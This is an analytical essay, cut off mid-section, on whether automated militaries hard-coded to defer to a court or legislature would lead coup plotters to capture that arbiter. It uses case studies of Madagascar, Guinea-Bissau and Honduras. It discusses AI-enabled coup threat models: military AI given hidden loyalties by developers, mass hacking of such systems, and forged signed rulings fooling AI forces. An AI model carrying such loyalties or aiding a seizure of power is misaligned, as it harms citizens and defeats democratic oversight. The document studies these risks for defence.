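# If automated armed forces defer to a constitutional arbiter, will coup plotters capture the arbiter?

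## The proposal, and the objection that plotters will capture the arbiter

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually through force or the threat of it. In a military coup, officers turn part of the army against the government. In a self-coup, someone who already holds executive office, most often a president, unlawfully takes more power by closing or taking over the bodies that limited their power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. To stage a coup, plotters have needed some soldiers to act for them and the rest to stay out of the way.

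Automated forces, in which AI systems carry out most orders instead of human soldiers, would change that. They would also need a rule for when two people both claim to command them, for instance a president whom the legislature has just removed and the vice-president it has sworn in. One proposal is to choose an institution in advance as the arbiter, such as a supreme court or a legislature, and to hard-code obedience to whomever it names, which means building that into the forces as a fixed rule. The objection is that plotters will stop courting soldiers and try to capture the arbiter, that is, to control what it decides or what others believe it has decided, because the army would then follow them.

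### Why coups have needed soldiers

Officers in a coup don't want to fire on fellow soldiers, and they all want to be on the winning side, so what each one does depends on what he expects the others to do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, gave this account in an August 2025 podcast interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He took it from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh.

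An officer who dislikes the president ordinarily still obeys, because he expects his colleagues to arrest him if he rebels. They would, because each of them also expects the others to side with the government. Plotters have to change that expectation for everyone at once. They occupy a few buildings that everyone recognises, take the radio station, and announce that the senior generals are with them. Sometimes they call the top commanders into a room, declare that all present have agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each officer concludes that the coup has succeeded, even if most of them would have preferred the old government.

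Small forces have therefore been enough to carry out coups. Davidson and colleagues report that sixty soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. The rest of the army only has to do nothing, and fear of bloodshed, confusion about what is happening or inertia can keep it from acting.

The same guessing game lets soldiers check whoever commands them. A colonel who refuses an order, or who spends two hours asking for it in writing, shows other officers that the outcome is still open. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists refusing or "slow-rolling" unlawful orders among the things that hold governments to account, and cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024. Established democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, and Davidson and colleagues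 attribute this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting the same of each other.

The check has limits. US service members must disobey unlawful orders, but Ghiotto argues in *(Un)Lawful Orders* that they lack the means to tell which orders are unlawful. In his example, a president loses an election, declares an insurgency, names his opponent as its cause and orders commandos to kill him. The president's lawyers argue that the order is legal. Courts-martial presume that orders are lawful, the test for an illegal one is vague, and a soldier who wrongly refuses can be punished and lose their career. Ghiotto calls the result a "gloss of legality", which he thinks gives officers every incentive to obey. A supreme court ruling would make such an order look more legal than any president's lawyer could.

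Automation could remove even this imperfect check. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limits have always constrained US presidential power, not least because nobody can closely supervise millions of employees, and that AI could carry a president's preferences directly into each employee's decisions. A robot that replaces a soldier has no career to lose and doesn't need to guess what its colleagues will do. Davidson told Filan that current US law might permit the military to program such robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

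A coup also doesn't require a fully automated army. Davidson said that if a tenth of the forces were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis, that tenth would be enough. The forces' default state is what they do when no valid decision has reached them, and in his example inaction is a dangerous default.

### How automated forces are in late 2026

The US armed forces are a long way from automation of this kind. The Pentagon is still setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring its scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new command of this rank requires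 legislation, but if Congress does not pass it, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority, according to the memo.

Weapons that fire without a human decision on each shot are much older. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) dates autonomy in lethal systems back half a century and points to Aegis and Patriot, air-defence systems that run on fixed if-then rules whose workings engineers can trace. General-purpose AI has entered military work more recently. Forethought mentions reports that Anthropic's model Claude played some part in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the fighting with Iran. With that sort of help, people still have to carry out the orders. It is also hard to generalise about how automated a force is, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions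 Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Current US policy on military AI names no arbiter. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its core policy on autonomous weapons since January 2023. The update is to ensure that the military adopts AI systems which "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines that chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Two people who claim the same command will disagree about who is "properly designated" and what is "lawful", and the definition doesn't specify who decides between them.

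Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. Suppliers cannot provide an outside check on their own, because the White House wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially alter one without the government's knowledge and approval. Forethought points out that the policy rests on a directive the Pentagon could withdraw at any time. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn of the risks of revising the directive quickly.

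For the rest of the world, the best evidence is a general statement by Davidson and colleagues, who wrote in April 2025 that existing military AI systems only follow instructions and that human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. If they are right, no state had built an arbiter into its military AI by then. We can't tell from American documents whether China or Russia has done so since.

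### What Forethought proposed for military AI

Davidson and colleagues begin with what could happen if nobody decides whether robot soldiers should put the law or the head of state first. In their scenario, a government buys the robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that they must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some situations the robots will then obey his illegal orders, and he could use such orders to carry out a coup.

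Their main remedy is to distribute control, so that no individual can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to keep the existing hierarchy. Junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, and a general can reach the weapons only through those officers, some of whom might refuse. Another way is to let large groups of weapons act together but require several senior officials to approve an order before it takes effect, with more approvals for larger changes of objective. A court might also have the power to veto unlawful orders.

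Whatever the command structure, they want developers to train the systems to comply with the law and to refuse orders to break it. They add some further safeguards:

- a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave a domestic insurrection to the human army (they call this one more speculative);
- several independent suppliers, so that one supplier's hidden loyalties could not decide the outcome;
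- a remote off-switch under human control that does not depend on how a trained model happens to behave;
- long and varied testing by independent teams before deployment.

None of this amounts to hard-coding an arbiter. A court with a veto can stop orders but cannot give them, so plotters who captured it could only keep the forces from acting. That power is less useful than command, but still very useful to plotters who have a small loyal unit and need everyone else to stay in barracks.

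Davidson and colleagues warn that people may not trust AI to judge the spirit of a law and may train it to follow the letter instead. A commander could then justify a coup with a loophole that human soldiers would not have taken seriously. Even without the legal skill to find one himself, he could use exclusive access to powerful AI advisers and plenty of computing power to search for arguments until he found one that the military systems accepted. Systems long trained to obey him might accept it more readily because it came from him.

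Constitutions contain material for such a search. Filan gave the slightly silly example that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution provides for an army and a navy and its framers had not thought of aircraft.

### A court that backs the coup

If the letter of the law is open to abuse and nobody trusts the AI to interpret the law, the obvious next step is to have someone else interpret it. In an appendix on ambiguous cases, Davidson and colleagues consider having a government appoint a committee and developers train AI systems to predict its judgments and act on them. Courts already serve as such a committee for questions of law.

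They then raise the objection themselves that a committee could stage a coup if widely deployed, superhuman AI systems fully deferred to it. They argue that courts do not have that power today because people would stop deferring to a court whose judgments became unreasonable enough. For example, the army would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive.

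Four months later, Davidson told Filan more bluntly that if all the Supreme Court judges decided they wanted a coup, AI that simply followed them would carry it out. He preferred that the systems follow the ruling the judges would give in good faith.

He also argued that a country which automates its army cannot avoid the question. Suppose California declares independence, illegally but with wide support in the rest of the United States. Today nobody has decided in advance what the army would do, so a power struggle would settle it. With automated forces, the design will already have determined the response, even if nobody thought about it. Declining to name an arbiter therefore does not leave the matter open as it is now. The forces might keep obeying the last person whose credential (a code, key, device or signature that a system takes as proof of authority) they accepted, or they might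 stop, and either response would favour somebody.

Compared with relying on human soldiers, hard-coding gives up the most when the abuse is flagrant, because any lieutenant could see through a court that claimed every power for itself. A captured court would more probably rule on something narrow, such as whether an election was void or a president's term had another year to run. If Ghiotto is right about the gloss of legality, many human officers would obey that ruling too. In these murkier cases hard-coding gives up less, namely the delay and doubt that people bring to an order they don't quite believe in.

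### Two claims in one objection

The objection combines two claims, that plotters will target judges, legislators or signing keys instead of colonels, and that coups will become easier. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the new targets could be harder to capture.

Suppose a coup in some country used to take sixty soldiers and one night, and after automation it takes five of the nine judges on the supreme court. The judges serve until they retire, sit in public and publish their reasons. A president who wants five loyal judges has to wait for vacancies or change the law on appointments, which makes his task harder than before and gives the opposition years to notice. But if he can dismiss judges at will and the court can act with only three present, two votes are enough to decide who commands the army, and those votes may be easier to get than a platoon.

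Whether an arbiter makes coups easier depends on what it is compared with. A hard-coded arbiter may well make some coups easier than they are with a human army, since no soldiers are left to refuse orders. But the alternative may be an automated army that obeys the head of state, and a president with such an army could stage a self-coup without capturing anyone. An arbiter could therefore make his coup easier than it was with human soldiers, but still harder than it would be with an automated army and no arbiter. Which comparison matters depends on whether armies will be automated anyway, and Davidson and colleagues think military competition is likely to drive automation.

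Coups could also become easier even if plotters leave the arbiter alone. Davidson and colleagues describe attackers who break into many military AI systems at once, and company executives who arrange for hidden loyalties to be built into systems that an army later buys. Neither group would need a judge on its side. If such a coup succeeded, the fault would lie in the forces' security, not in the choice of arbiter.

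### Three kinds of capture

Capture of membership means adding, removing or replacing the people who sit on the arbiter. For example, a ruling party with two allies on a supreme court of nine could pass a law creating six more seats and fill them with supporters, giving it eight votes out of fifteen. Changing the number of judges, or filling seats irregularly, to obtain a friendly majority is called court packing. It takes time and everyone can see it, but each step may be legal.

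Plotters can capture the procedure by controlling who can attend, who presides or when a vote takes place, without replacing any members. For example, a 100-member legislature might have 55 members who oppose the plotters and 45 who support them, with a quorum of 51. If police at the gate let in all 45 supporters and only six opponents, there is a quorum and the plotters' motion passes by 45 votes to 6. This takes only an afternoon, but it requires police officers who are willing to keep members out, so the plotters again need the cooperation of armed people, though on a smaller scale.

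Capture of the message means controlling the broadcasts, communications or credentials through which the decision reaches the forces, without changing the decision itself. For example, a court might rule 7 to 2 against plotters who have stolen the key it uses to sign its rulings. The plotters could then send the forces a forged ruling in their favor, which would pass the signature check, and the forces would obey it. If the forces' default state without a ruling suits the plotters, they can just cut the court's connection.

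Automated forces look most exposed to this last kind. A captain who receives a strange ruling can call a friend at headquarters or turn on the television. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems, by default, to have much less context than people and to be easier to fool, including with false information about recent events. Giving the forces better sources of information would narrow the gap, but it would also give plotters more channels to attack.

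### What would count as evidence

Past coups cannot test hard-coding directly, because the soldiers in them could refuse. They can still bear on both claims.

Cases where plotters move against a court or legislature before they move troops, or where their plans show they thought they needed its decision, support the claim that plotters change their target. The support is stronger if these cases occur mainly in countries whose armies habitually follow that institution. Cases where soldiers seize power first and deal with the judges afterwards are evidence against the claim, but only limited evidence. Those soldiers did not need the arbiter because their troops would act without its approval, which hard-coded forces would not do.

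To assess the claim that coups become easier, it helps to know how many people each plot needed, how long it took, and how early outsiders could see it coming. We can then ask, for each case, what forces that always obeyed the arbiter would have done in place of the soldiers who were there.

| What happened | What hard-coded forces would have done | Bearing on the claim that coups become easier |
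|---|---|---|
| Plotters captured the arbiter, and soldiers refused to follow it | Obeyed, and completed the coup | Supports it |
| Plotters captured the arbiter, and soldiers followed it | The same as the soldiers | Little either way, since the human check did not work |
| The arbiter ruled against the plotters, and soldiers backed them anyway | Refused the plotters | Counts against it |
| The arbiter could not meet, or its decision did not arrive | Whatever the default state prescribes | Depends on the default state |

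If the plotters in the third row had faced hard-coded forces, they would have known it, and some of those who ignored the arbiter would have tried to capture it first. A case in that row therefore counts heavily against the claim only if the arbiter would have been difficult to capture. The known cases also probably make capture look easier than it is, because a president who gives up on a coup after deciding that he could never win a majority on his supreme court leaves nothing for historians to record.

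## Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, 2025: soldiers act first and deal with the arbiter afterwards

Human soldiers usually seize power first and deal afterwards with the court or commission that is supposed to decide who holds it. Two African coups, six weeks apart in late 2025, followed this pattern in different ways. In Madagascar, a colonel took power and the constitutional court approved it the same day. In Guinea-Bissau, armed men wrecked the election commission before it could announce who had won the presidency, and a general then took office without any ruling.

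### Madagascar: the court appoints the colonel who had suspended it

Protests over power and water cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025, and soldiers joined them over the weekend of 11 October. The soldiers included members of CAPSAT, an army corps whose official duties are administrative. CAPSAT had also played a pivotal role in the 2009 coup that first made Andry Rajoelina president. Rajoelina left the country on 12 October without resigning.

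Taha (2025) describes the events of 14 October in *Madagascar protests*. Rajoelina announced that he was dissolving the National Assembly, but the deputies met anyway and 130 of them voted to impeach him. Shortly afterwards Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT said on national radio, "We have taken the power", and announced that the military was dissolving every institution except the Assembly. The military suspended the High Constitutional Court, the Senate and the electoral body. Later that day the same court declared the presidency vacant and invited Randrianirina to act as head of state. According to Reuters' *Madagascar's top court invites army colonel to serve as president* (2025), the court explained on its website that Rajoelina could not perform his duties and had left the country.

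The judges were answering a request that Siteny Randrianasoloniaiko, a vice-president of the Assembly, had lodged only the day before. He had asked them for a way out of the political crisis. Midi Madagasikara's *Siteny Randrianasoloniaiko* (2026) quotes the decision, in which the judges wrote that they meant to use the court's "power to regulate the institutions of the state" and therefore had no need to decide whether the request was admissible. They then worked down the line of succession:

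1. Rajoelina had "passively" abandoned power by leaving, so the presidency was vacant.
2. The president of the Senate should have replaced him, but that post was vacant too, because the Senate's standing committee had ousted its holder on 12 October.
3. The government should then have acted as head of state collectively, but the judges found it unable to do so.
4. This left "the competent military authority", represented by Colonel Randrianirina.

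Almost every step has drawn complaints. In *Rebuilding and constitutional transition in Madagascar*, the political scientist Ramasy (2025) argues that a vice-president of the Assembly had no right to refer the matter. He also finds no explicit legal basis for the power to regulate institutions, which rests only on a decision the court made during a crisis in 2018. That decision had helped Rajoelina's party by letting it propose the prime minister. The Senate's rules require a two-thirds vote of senators to remove its president, and the standing committee had acted without one. Ramasy concludes that the court legalised a coup, in line with earlier decisions in 1972, 1975, 2002 and 2009.

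The legal scholar Parashu (2025), in *A Constitution to the Rescue?*, views the judges more favourably. He thinks they followed the letter of the constitution and helped to bring about a transition without further victims. He also doubts that they were biased, since a biased court would probably have put Rajoelina back in office. His argument shows that the judges were not loyal to Rajoelina, but not that they were independent of the soldiers. By his account, the president appoints three of the nine judges, and each chamber of parliament elects two more, usually in line with the president's wishes. Rajoelina and chambers friendly to him could therefore have filled seven of the nine seats, but this did not help him once the army had changed sides.

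### What the court's signature was worth

Randrianirina did not need the court to control the army, and he had suspended it before it ruled for him, but he still found the ruling useful. Channels TV's *Army Colonel To Be Sworn In As Madagascar President* (2025) reports that he denied having staged a coup and pointed to the court's backing. He took the oath on 17 October. He appointed a prime minister in the Government of Madagascar's *Décret n° 2025-1101* (2025), citing the court's decision as a legal basis directly after the constitution, and he was still citing it in decrees in 2026.

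The ruling may also have helped him abroad. The regional bloc, the Southern African Development Community (SADC), did not suspend Madagascar, and the African research institute ISS attributes this to the court having handed him power. The African Union suspended the country anyway. But SADC did suspend Madagascar after the 2009 coup, which the court had also legalised if Ramasy is right, and this weakens the ISS explanation.

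The court attached a condition, asking Randrianirina to organise elections within 60 days, according to APA News' *Madagascar court names military man interim president*. He promised them in 18 to 24 months. The 60 days ran out on 13 December without elections, and nobody made him comply. Hard-coded forces would also have kept obeying him unless their designers had provided for conditions and expiry dates. If they had, the forces would have stopped obeying him on day 61, and he would have had a strong reason to get the deadline extended.

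On 23 December his government replaced three judges whom Rajoelina had appointed. A presidential decree stated that the old judges had resigned. They denied it and reported that armed soldiers had escorted them from their homes to their successors' swearing-in, according to International IDEA's *Junta replaces three Constitutional Court judges following disputed resignations* (2025).

The change in the court's membership may have affected a ruling within months. In May 2026 an opposition member of parliament, Antoine Rajerison, asked the court to remove Randrianirina for serious violations of the constitution. Africanews' *Madagascar’s top court dismisses lawmaker’s bid to oust military ruler* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the request as inadmissible. Four judges had voted to admit it. If all nine sat, the request failed by one vote, and the three judges who arrived in December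 could have decided the outcome.

Prosecutors then sought to charge the four with conspiracy and endangering state security, and two of the four resigned in June. allAfrica's *Deux hauts magistrats ciblés par une demande de poursuite démissionnent* (2026) reports that one of them, Merlin Rasolonandrasana, complained of persistent interference by the executive, although he described his departure as voluntary. It isn't clear how far Randrianirina directed this. He had publicly sided with the court against his justice minister and said that nobody should prosecute judges for their decisions (Mandimbisoa R., *Le président de la Refondation apporte son soutien à la HCC*, 2026).

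This later history supports the capture objection better than the coup does. In October 2025 the colonel had troops and could treat the court as optional. Once he based his authority on its ruling, his opponents could ask the same court to take that authority away, so control of its seats became valuable.

The court has since reversed its position on who may petition it. On 2 December 2026 it rejected a request from Randrianasoloniaiko, whom the Assembly had just removed from his post, ruling that he and his three colleagues had no standing. It also refused to use its power to regulate institutions. Four of the nine judges had been replaced since the court accepted his request of October 2025, by Midi Madagasikara's count. The promised elections are also falling behind schedule. *Calendrier Electoral* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that a constitutional referendum is now the main vote planned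 for 2027 and that a presidential election that year looks less likely.

### Guinea-Bissau: armed men destroy the count

Guinea-Bissau held presidential and legislative elections on 23 November 2025. The incumbent president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, and his challenger, Fernando Dias da Costa, each claimed victory, and the National Electoral Commission had not yet published the results.

On the morning of 26 November, men in balaclavas burst into the room where the electoral commission's staff were adding up the votes. According to Idriça Djaló, a spokesperson for the commission quoted by African Insider, the men arrested the commission's president and five Supreme Court judges, threatened 45 staff and took their phones and computers. They destroyed the tally sheets there, except those for Bissau, the capital, and intercepted the sheets on their way from two regions, Oio and Cacheu. They also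 destroyed the main server, which held the national counting software, according to Lusa (2025). Djaló said the electoral process "works in a cascade", so a failure at one stage stops everything after it. On 2 December the commission announced that it could not finish the count.

The military seized power on the day of the raid and installed General Horta Inta-a, a former army chief of staff, as head of a government that was to last one year. The commission did not identify the armed men (Associated Press, 2025), so the link between the raid and the junta is inferred from the timing and from who benefited. Who benefited is itself disputed, because opposition figures and regional actors suspected Embaló of staging the takeover to halt the election and keep his influence (International IDEA, 2025). He later left the country.

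The West African bloc ECOWAS and the African Union both suspended Guinea-Bissau. On 26 November 2026, exactly a year after the coup, Inta-a postponed the elections until November 2028. According to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Delays Presidential Vote for 2 Years* (2026), he cited a lack of "technical, material and financial conditions"; the raid had destroyed much of the technical capacity to hold a vote.

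### If the ruling had to come first

Randrianirina wanted the arbiter's signature, whereas the raiders in Bissau prevented the arbiter from signing anything. In both countries, the plotters used force before any ruling. Under hard-coding, they would have to reverse that order, because the automated forces would act only after a ruling.

If Madagascar's whole army had been automated and hard-coded to defer to the High Constitutional Court, CAPSAT's machines could not have joined the protesters on 11 October, because the court had not ruled. Rajoelina, who said he had fled to protect his life, might then have stayed, and the judges would have had no absent president to replace. Randrianirina would have had to win over the judges without any troops to back him, which would have been much harder than what he did. On this point, Madagascar counts against the claim that hard-coding makes coups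 easier.

Once the soldiers had moved, however, the ruling was easy to get. It took one deputy, one day and, assuming the court decides by simple majority, five judges willing to overlook the rules. We can't tell how much the judges acted from fear, from conviction or from a wish to end the crisis. If they acted mainly from fear, automation would help by removing the mutinous soldiers they feared. If they acted from conviction, they might have ruled the same way for any popular claimant, and an automated army would have obeyed that claimant at once.

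Designers might try to guard against this by having the forces check a ruling before obeying it. A check on who referred the matter to the court would only have caused delay. The constitution lets a quarter of either chamber's members refer a matter, and 130 deputies voted against Rajoelina the day after the original request, so Randrianasoloniaiko could probably have collected the signatures in an afternoon. A check on the line of succession would have been harder to satisfy, because the Senate's president had lost his post without the required vote. But a system that makes such a check is interpreting the constitution itself and overruling the court, which naming an arbiter was meant to avoid.

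The forces would also have needed to know which institutions still existed. Rajoelina claimed to have dissolved the Assembly before it impeached him. APA News' *Madagascar presidency condemns attempted coup* reports that Randrianasoloniaiko replied that the decree was void because it lacked an official signature and the presidential seal. If the Assembly had been the arbiter, command of the army could have depended on this dispute.

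Guinea-Bissau is more worrying for hard-coding. An election commission doesn't normally settle disputes over military command, but its results determine who the next commander-in-chief will be, so any arbiter would depend on it. With human soldiers, the raid alone gave nobody power, and a general still had to take over. With hard-coded forces, the outcome would have depended on their default state. If they kept obeying the sitting president until a new result arrived, Embaló could have stayed in command indefinitely, because none could arrive. If they stopped obeying anyone, whoever had a few dozen armed men of his own would have had the advantage. Either way, a raid on one building could have had the effect of a coup, unless the forces also had standing orders to protect the commission and copies of the tally sheets existed elsewhere.

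### Do plotters change methods when one route closes?

We can't tell from two coups what plotters would do if they could no longer act first. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the best-known account of how plotters' methods have changed, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argues that open-ended coups, executive coups and blatant election-day fraud have all become rarer since the Cold War. In an open-ended coup the new rulers make no promise to leave, and "executive coup" is her term for a self-coup by an elected leader.

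She finds that three other methods have become more common in their place. In promissory coups, the leaders claim to be defending democracy and promise elections soon. In what she calls executive aggrandisement, elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, often through courts, legislatures or referendums. The third method is to tilt elections long before polling day.

By her count, promissory coups made up 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards. Both 2025 coups fit the category, and both sets of rulers have let their timetables slip, as juntas generally do. Yukawa and colleagues, in *Coups and Framing* (2020), also compared the reasons militaries gave for seizing power and found that appeals to democracy became more common after the Cold War. Randrianirina had a receptive audience too. In a late 2024 survey cited by Ramasy, 60% of Malagasy respondents thought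 it legitimate for the army to take control when elected leaders abuse their power.

None of this shows that plotters switched methods. The share of coups that are promissory can rise even as their number falls. To illustrate with invented totals, if one period had 100 successful coups, 35 of them promissory, and the next had 20, 17 of them promissory, the share would rise from 35% to 85%. Much of the change is also in what officers announce on the radio after taking power, and they can change that without changing how they take it.

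The shift from coups to executive aggrandisement doesn't demonstrate substitution, because officers stage most coups, whereas presidents and prime ministers carry out executive aggrandisement. Coups could have declined because foreign governments stopped tolerating them, while elected leaders became bolder for unrelated reasons. To demonstrate substitution, a researcher would need to find plotters who wanted to use troops, concluded that they couldn't, and went after a court or legislature instead. Soldiers can also still take power by force, and since 2020 they have also done so in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon.

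Madagascar allows a nearly direct comparison, because the same army unit, CAPSAT, was behind both the 2009 and 2025 coups. The comparison shows little substitution. Both times the unit mutinied, its candidate took power and the court accepted this. SADC's response differed more between the two coups.

These data therefore only weakly support the claim that plotters will change their target. They also come from conditions in which plotters have less reason to change it. A junta that seizes power openly today risks sanctions and suspension from regional bodies, which many juntas have put up with. Hard-coding deference to the arbiter would give plotters a much stronger reason to target it first. Cases in which soldiers waited for a ruling are a better guide to what plotters would do then. In Honduras in 2009, for example, soldiers removed the president after a court issued a warrant.

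## Honduras, 2009–2015: the army acts on a court's order, and Congress later replaces the judges

On 28 June 2009, Honduran soldiers arrested President Manuel Zelaya on a warrant from a Supreme Court judge. Their commanders had already sided with the courts against him that week. Automated forces hard-coded to defer to a court would have to do much the same, except that the soldiers went further than the warrant. In December 2012 Congress dismissed four of the Court's judges in one night and later filled their chamber with new ones. In 2015 that chamber lifted the ban on presidential re-election.

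### The army sides with the courts over a poll

Zelaya wanted to ask voters whether the November 2009 elections should include a "fourth ballot box", at which they would decide whether to convene an assembly to change the constitution. The constitution barred presidents from serving again and barred anyone from amending that rule. His opponents suspected him of trying to stay in power. He replied that any changes would come after he had left office.

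Lower courts issued the first rulings against Zelaya, according to the Law Library of Congress' *Constitutional Law Issues*, a US analysis from August 2009. An administrative court suspended the consultation on 27 May. Zelaya had replaced it with an "opinion poll" the day before, so the court extended its order to any other act with the same aim. He had ordered the armed forces to help with the logistics, and he carried on after losing an appeal on 16 June.

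General Romeo Vásquez Velásquez, the head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, refused to take charge of the ballot boxes because the courts had ruled against the poll. Zelaya dismissed him on 24 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Honduran Political Crisis, June 2009-January 2010* reports that 36 other commanders then resigned, including the heads of the army, navy and air force. On 25 June the Supreme Court suspended the general's dismissal, and Zelaya publicly refused to comply.

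President Zelaya now said that General Vásquez was dismissed, and the Supreme Court said that he still held his post. Hard-coding is meant to settle this kind of dispute, and automated forces bound to the Supreme Court would have stayed with Vásquez, as the officers did. But the Court did not rule until 25 June. Forces bound only to the Supreme Court would have kept helping Zelaya until then with a poll that a lower court had banned a month earlier. If they were bound to every court instead, plotters could look for one friendly administrative judge.

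### An arrest warrant and a flight to Costa Rica

The chief prosecutor charged Zelaya with treason, abuse of authority and two other crimes. Tomás Arita Valle, the judge who handled the case, later told the country's truth commission what happened, and the commission published its interviews in *Testimonios. Para que los hechos no se repitan* (Comisión de la Verdad y la Reconciliación, 2011). Around midday on 25 June, the Court's president called the judges to a meeting at 4:30 p.m. The Court's registry recorded the charges as arriving at 4:00 p.m. The president summarised them aloud, and the judges, who had not seen the document, chose Arita to take the case.

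Arita approved Zelaya's arrest and a search of his home the following day. He sent the order to the army because prosecutors doubted that the police, whose minister answered to Zelaya, would carry it out. He set no date for the arrest. Vásquez, the general whom Zelaya had tried to dismiss, proposed the officer who would lead it, and Arita appointed him.

Soldiers stormed the presidential residence at about 5 a.m. on 28 June 2009 and flew Zelaya to Costa Rica in his pyjamas. *Honduras*, a report by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, cites his daughter's account that about 200 soldiers took part. The warrant covered only the arrest and the search, and the constitution forbids expelling a Honduran from the country. The army's lawyers argued that bringing him before a judge would have set off violence and endangered many lives, including his own. A Supreme Court judge accepted a similar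 argument in January 2010 when he dismissed charges against the military command.

Automated forces that followed the warrant exactly would have done better than the soldiers on this point, because they would have taken Zelaya to a judge. Congress would have found it harder to declare the presidency vacant while the president was awaiting trial in the capital.

Hard-coding in its simplest form might not have covered the warrant, though, because it only specifies whom forces obey, and Arita had not named a new commander. The prosecutor had asked the Court to suspend Zelaya from office, but the soldiers acted before the Court had ruled on that request. Zelaya, still president, could have ordered the machines holding him to let him go. To prevent that, designers would need a second rule, under which the arbiter's order against a person overrides that person's own orders.

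The judges might also have approved the exile if they had been asked. On the day of the raid, the Supreme Court announced that the armed forces had defended the rule of law on a competent judge's order. In a 2015 judgment on the dismissal of four other Honduran judges after the coup, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights observed that none of the Supreme Court's statements mentioned the flight abroad. Under hard-coding, someone on the Supreme Court would have had to order the flight in writing, in clear violation of the constitution. Some judges who were content to say nothing afterwards might have refused to sign.

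The Court released the warrant only on 30 June, and some people told the Inter-American Commission that none had existed at the time of the arrest. Automated forces that accept secret orders cannot check them against a public record, so plotters can more easily deceive them with a forged order. But if the forces act only on published orders, the person they are coming to arrest is warned. A power cut of at least five hours also kept radio and television stations from reporting the coup, so machines looking for outside confirmation that morning would have found little.

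### Congress chooses a new president

Later that morning the secretary of Congress read out what he presented as Zelaya's letter of resignation, which cited "political erosion" and ill health. Zelaya said from Costa Rica that he had never signed one. Roberto Micheletti, then president of Congress, told the Comisión de la Verdad y la Reconciliación that he did not know who had brought the letter, and that Congress had left it out of its later decree because it was irrelevant. That decree removed Zelaya and made Micheletti president, since he was next in line after the vice-president's resignation six months earlier.

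It was unclear whether Congress could remove a president. Honduras had repealed its impeachment clause in 2003, and Congress relied mainly on a power to "approve or disapprove" the administrative conduct of other branches of government. The U.S. Law Library of Congress concluded that the Honduran Congress, which also had the power to interpret the constitution, had read "disapprove" to include removal. Other lawyers objected that only the courts could remove a president, and that the presidency was not vacant because the president had neither resigned nor stood trial.

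The Supreme Court never ruled directly on the question, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 29 June it sent Zelaya's case to an ordinary court on the ground that he no longer held high office, and in August it described the change of president as a "constitutional succession". Forces bound to the Court would have had no ruling on 28 June about who their commander was, and a day later they would have had to infer it from a decision about where to try Zelaya. Until then, their default state would have determined whom they obeyed. If the default was to keep obeying the last recognised president, they would still have been taking orders from Zelaya.

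The Court's support did little for Micheletti abroad. No country recognised his government, and the Organization of American States suspended Honduras within a week.

The truth commission reported in July 2011 that Zelaya's removal was a coup, not a constitutional succession, but it also partly blamed him for interfering with the other branches of government (The Tico Times, *Truth commission*, 2011). It faulted him for ignoring court orders and found no formal process in the constitution for removing an official in his position (JURIST, *Honduras truth commission says coup against Zelaya was unconstitutional*, 2011). In *Fixing Honduras*, the commission's legal advisers, Feldman, Landau and Sheppard (2011), called for the constitution to set out clear grounds and procedures for removal. Americas Quarterly's *Caudillos Can Be Already Removed from Office in Honduras* disagreed, arguing that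 the law already provided for trials of senior officials and that the authorities had not followed it.

The commission concluded that the Supreme Court had "abandoned its role of arbitrator, and became a protagonist" in removing Zelaya. This criticism holds whether or not anyone had captured the judges. They were in a poor position to be neutral because Zelaya was openly defying one of their orders. Any court or legislature that serves as arbiter may end up in this position, because a president trying to escape its control is likely to quarrel with it first.

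The coup is therefore weak evidence that an arbiter makes coups easier. The soldiers did roughly what the Court wanted, and hard-coded forces would have done so too, though they might not have flown Zelaya out of the country. The coup is better evidence that an arbiter can take part in a coup without being captured. The Honduran judges did not all have to want a coup, as in Davidson's example. They only had to approve an arrest and not object to what followed.

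### Four judges dismissed before dawn

Five of the Supreme Court's 15 judges sat in its Constitutional Chamber, which decides whether laws are constitutional. Four of those five had joined the Court in January 2009, so they were on it at the time of the coup. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso Gutiérrez Navas y otros Vs. Honduras* (2023) recounts how those four lost their seats.

In 2012 the chamber struck down three laws, including one providing for "model cities". President Porfirio Lobo, who had won the November 2009 election, responded to one ruling by saying that a supreme court was not going to stop his government. On 27 November the chamber voted 4–1 against a law for purging the police. Lobo publicly asked whether the judges were on the side of criminals or of honest people.

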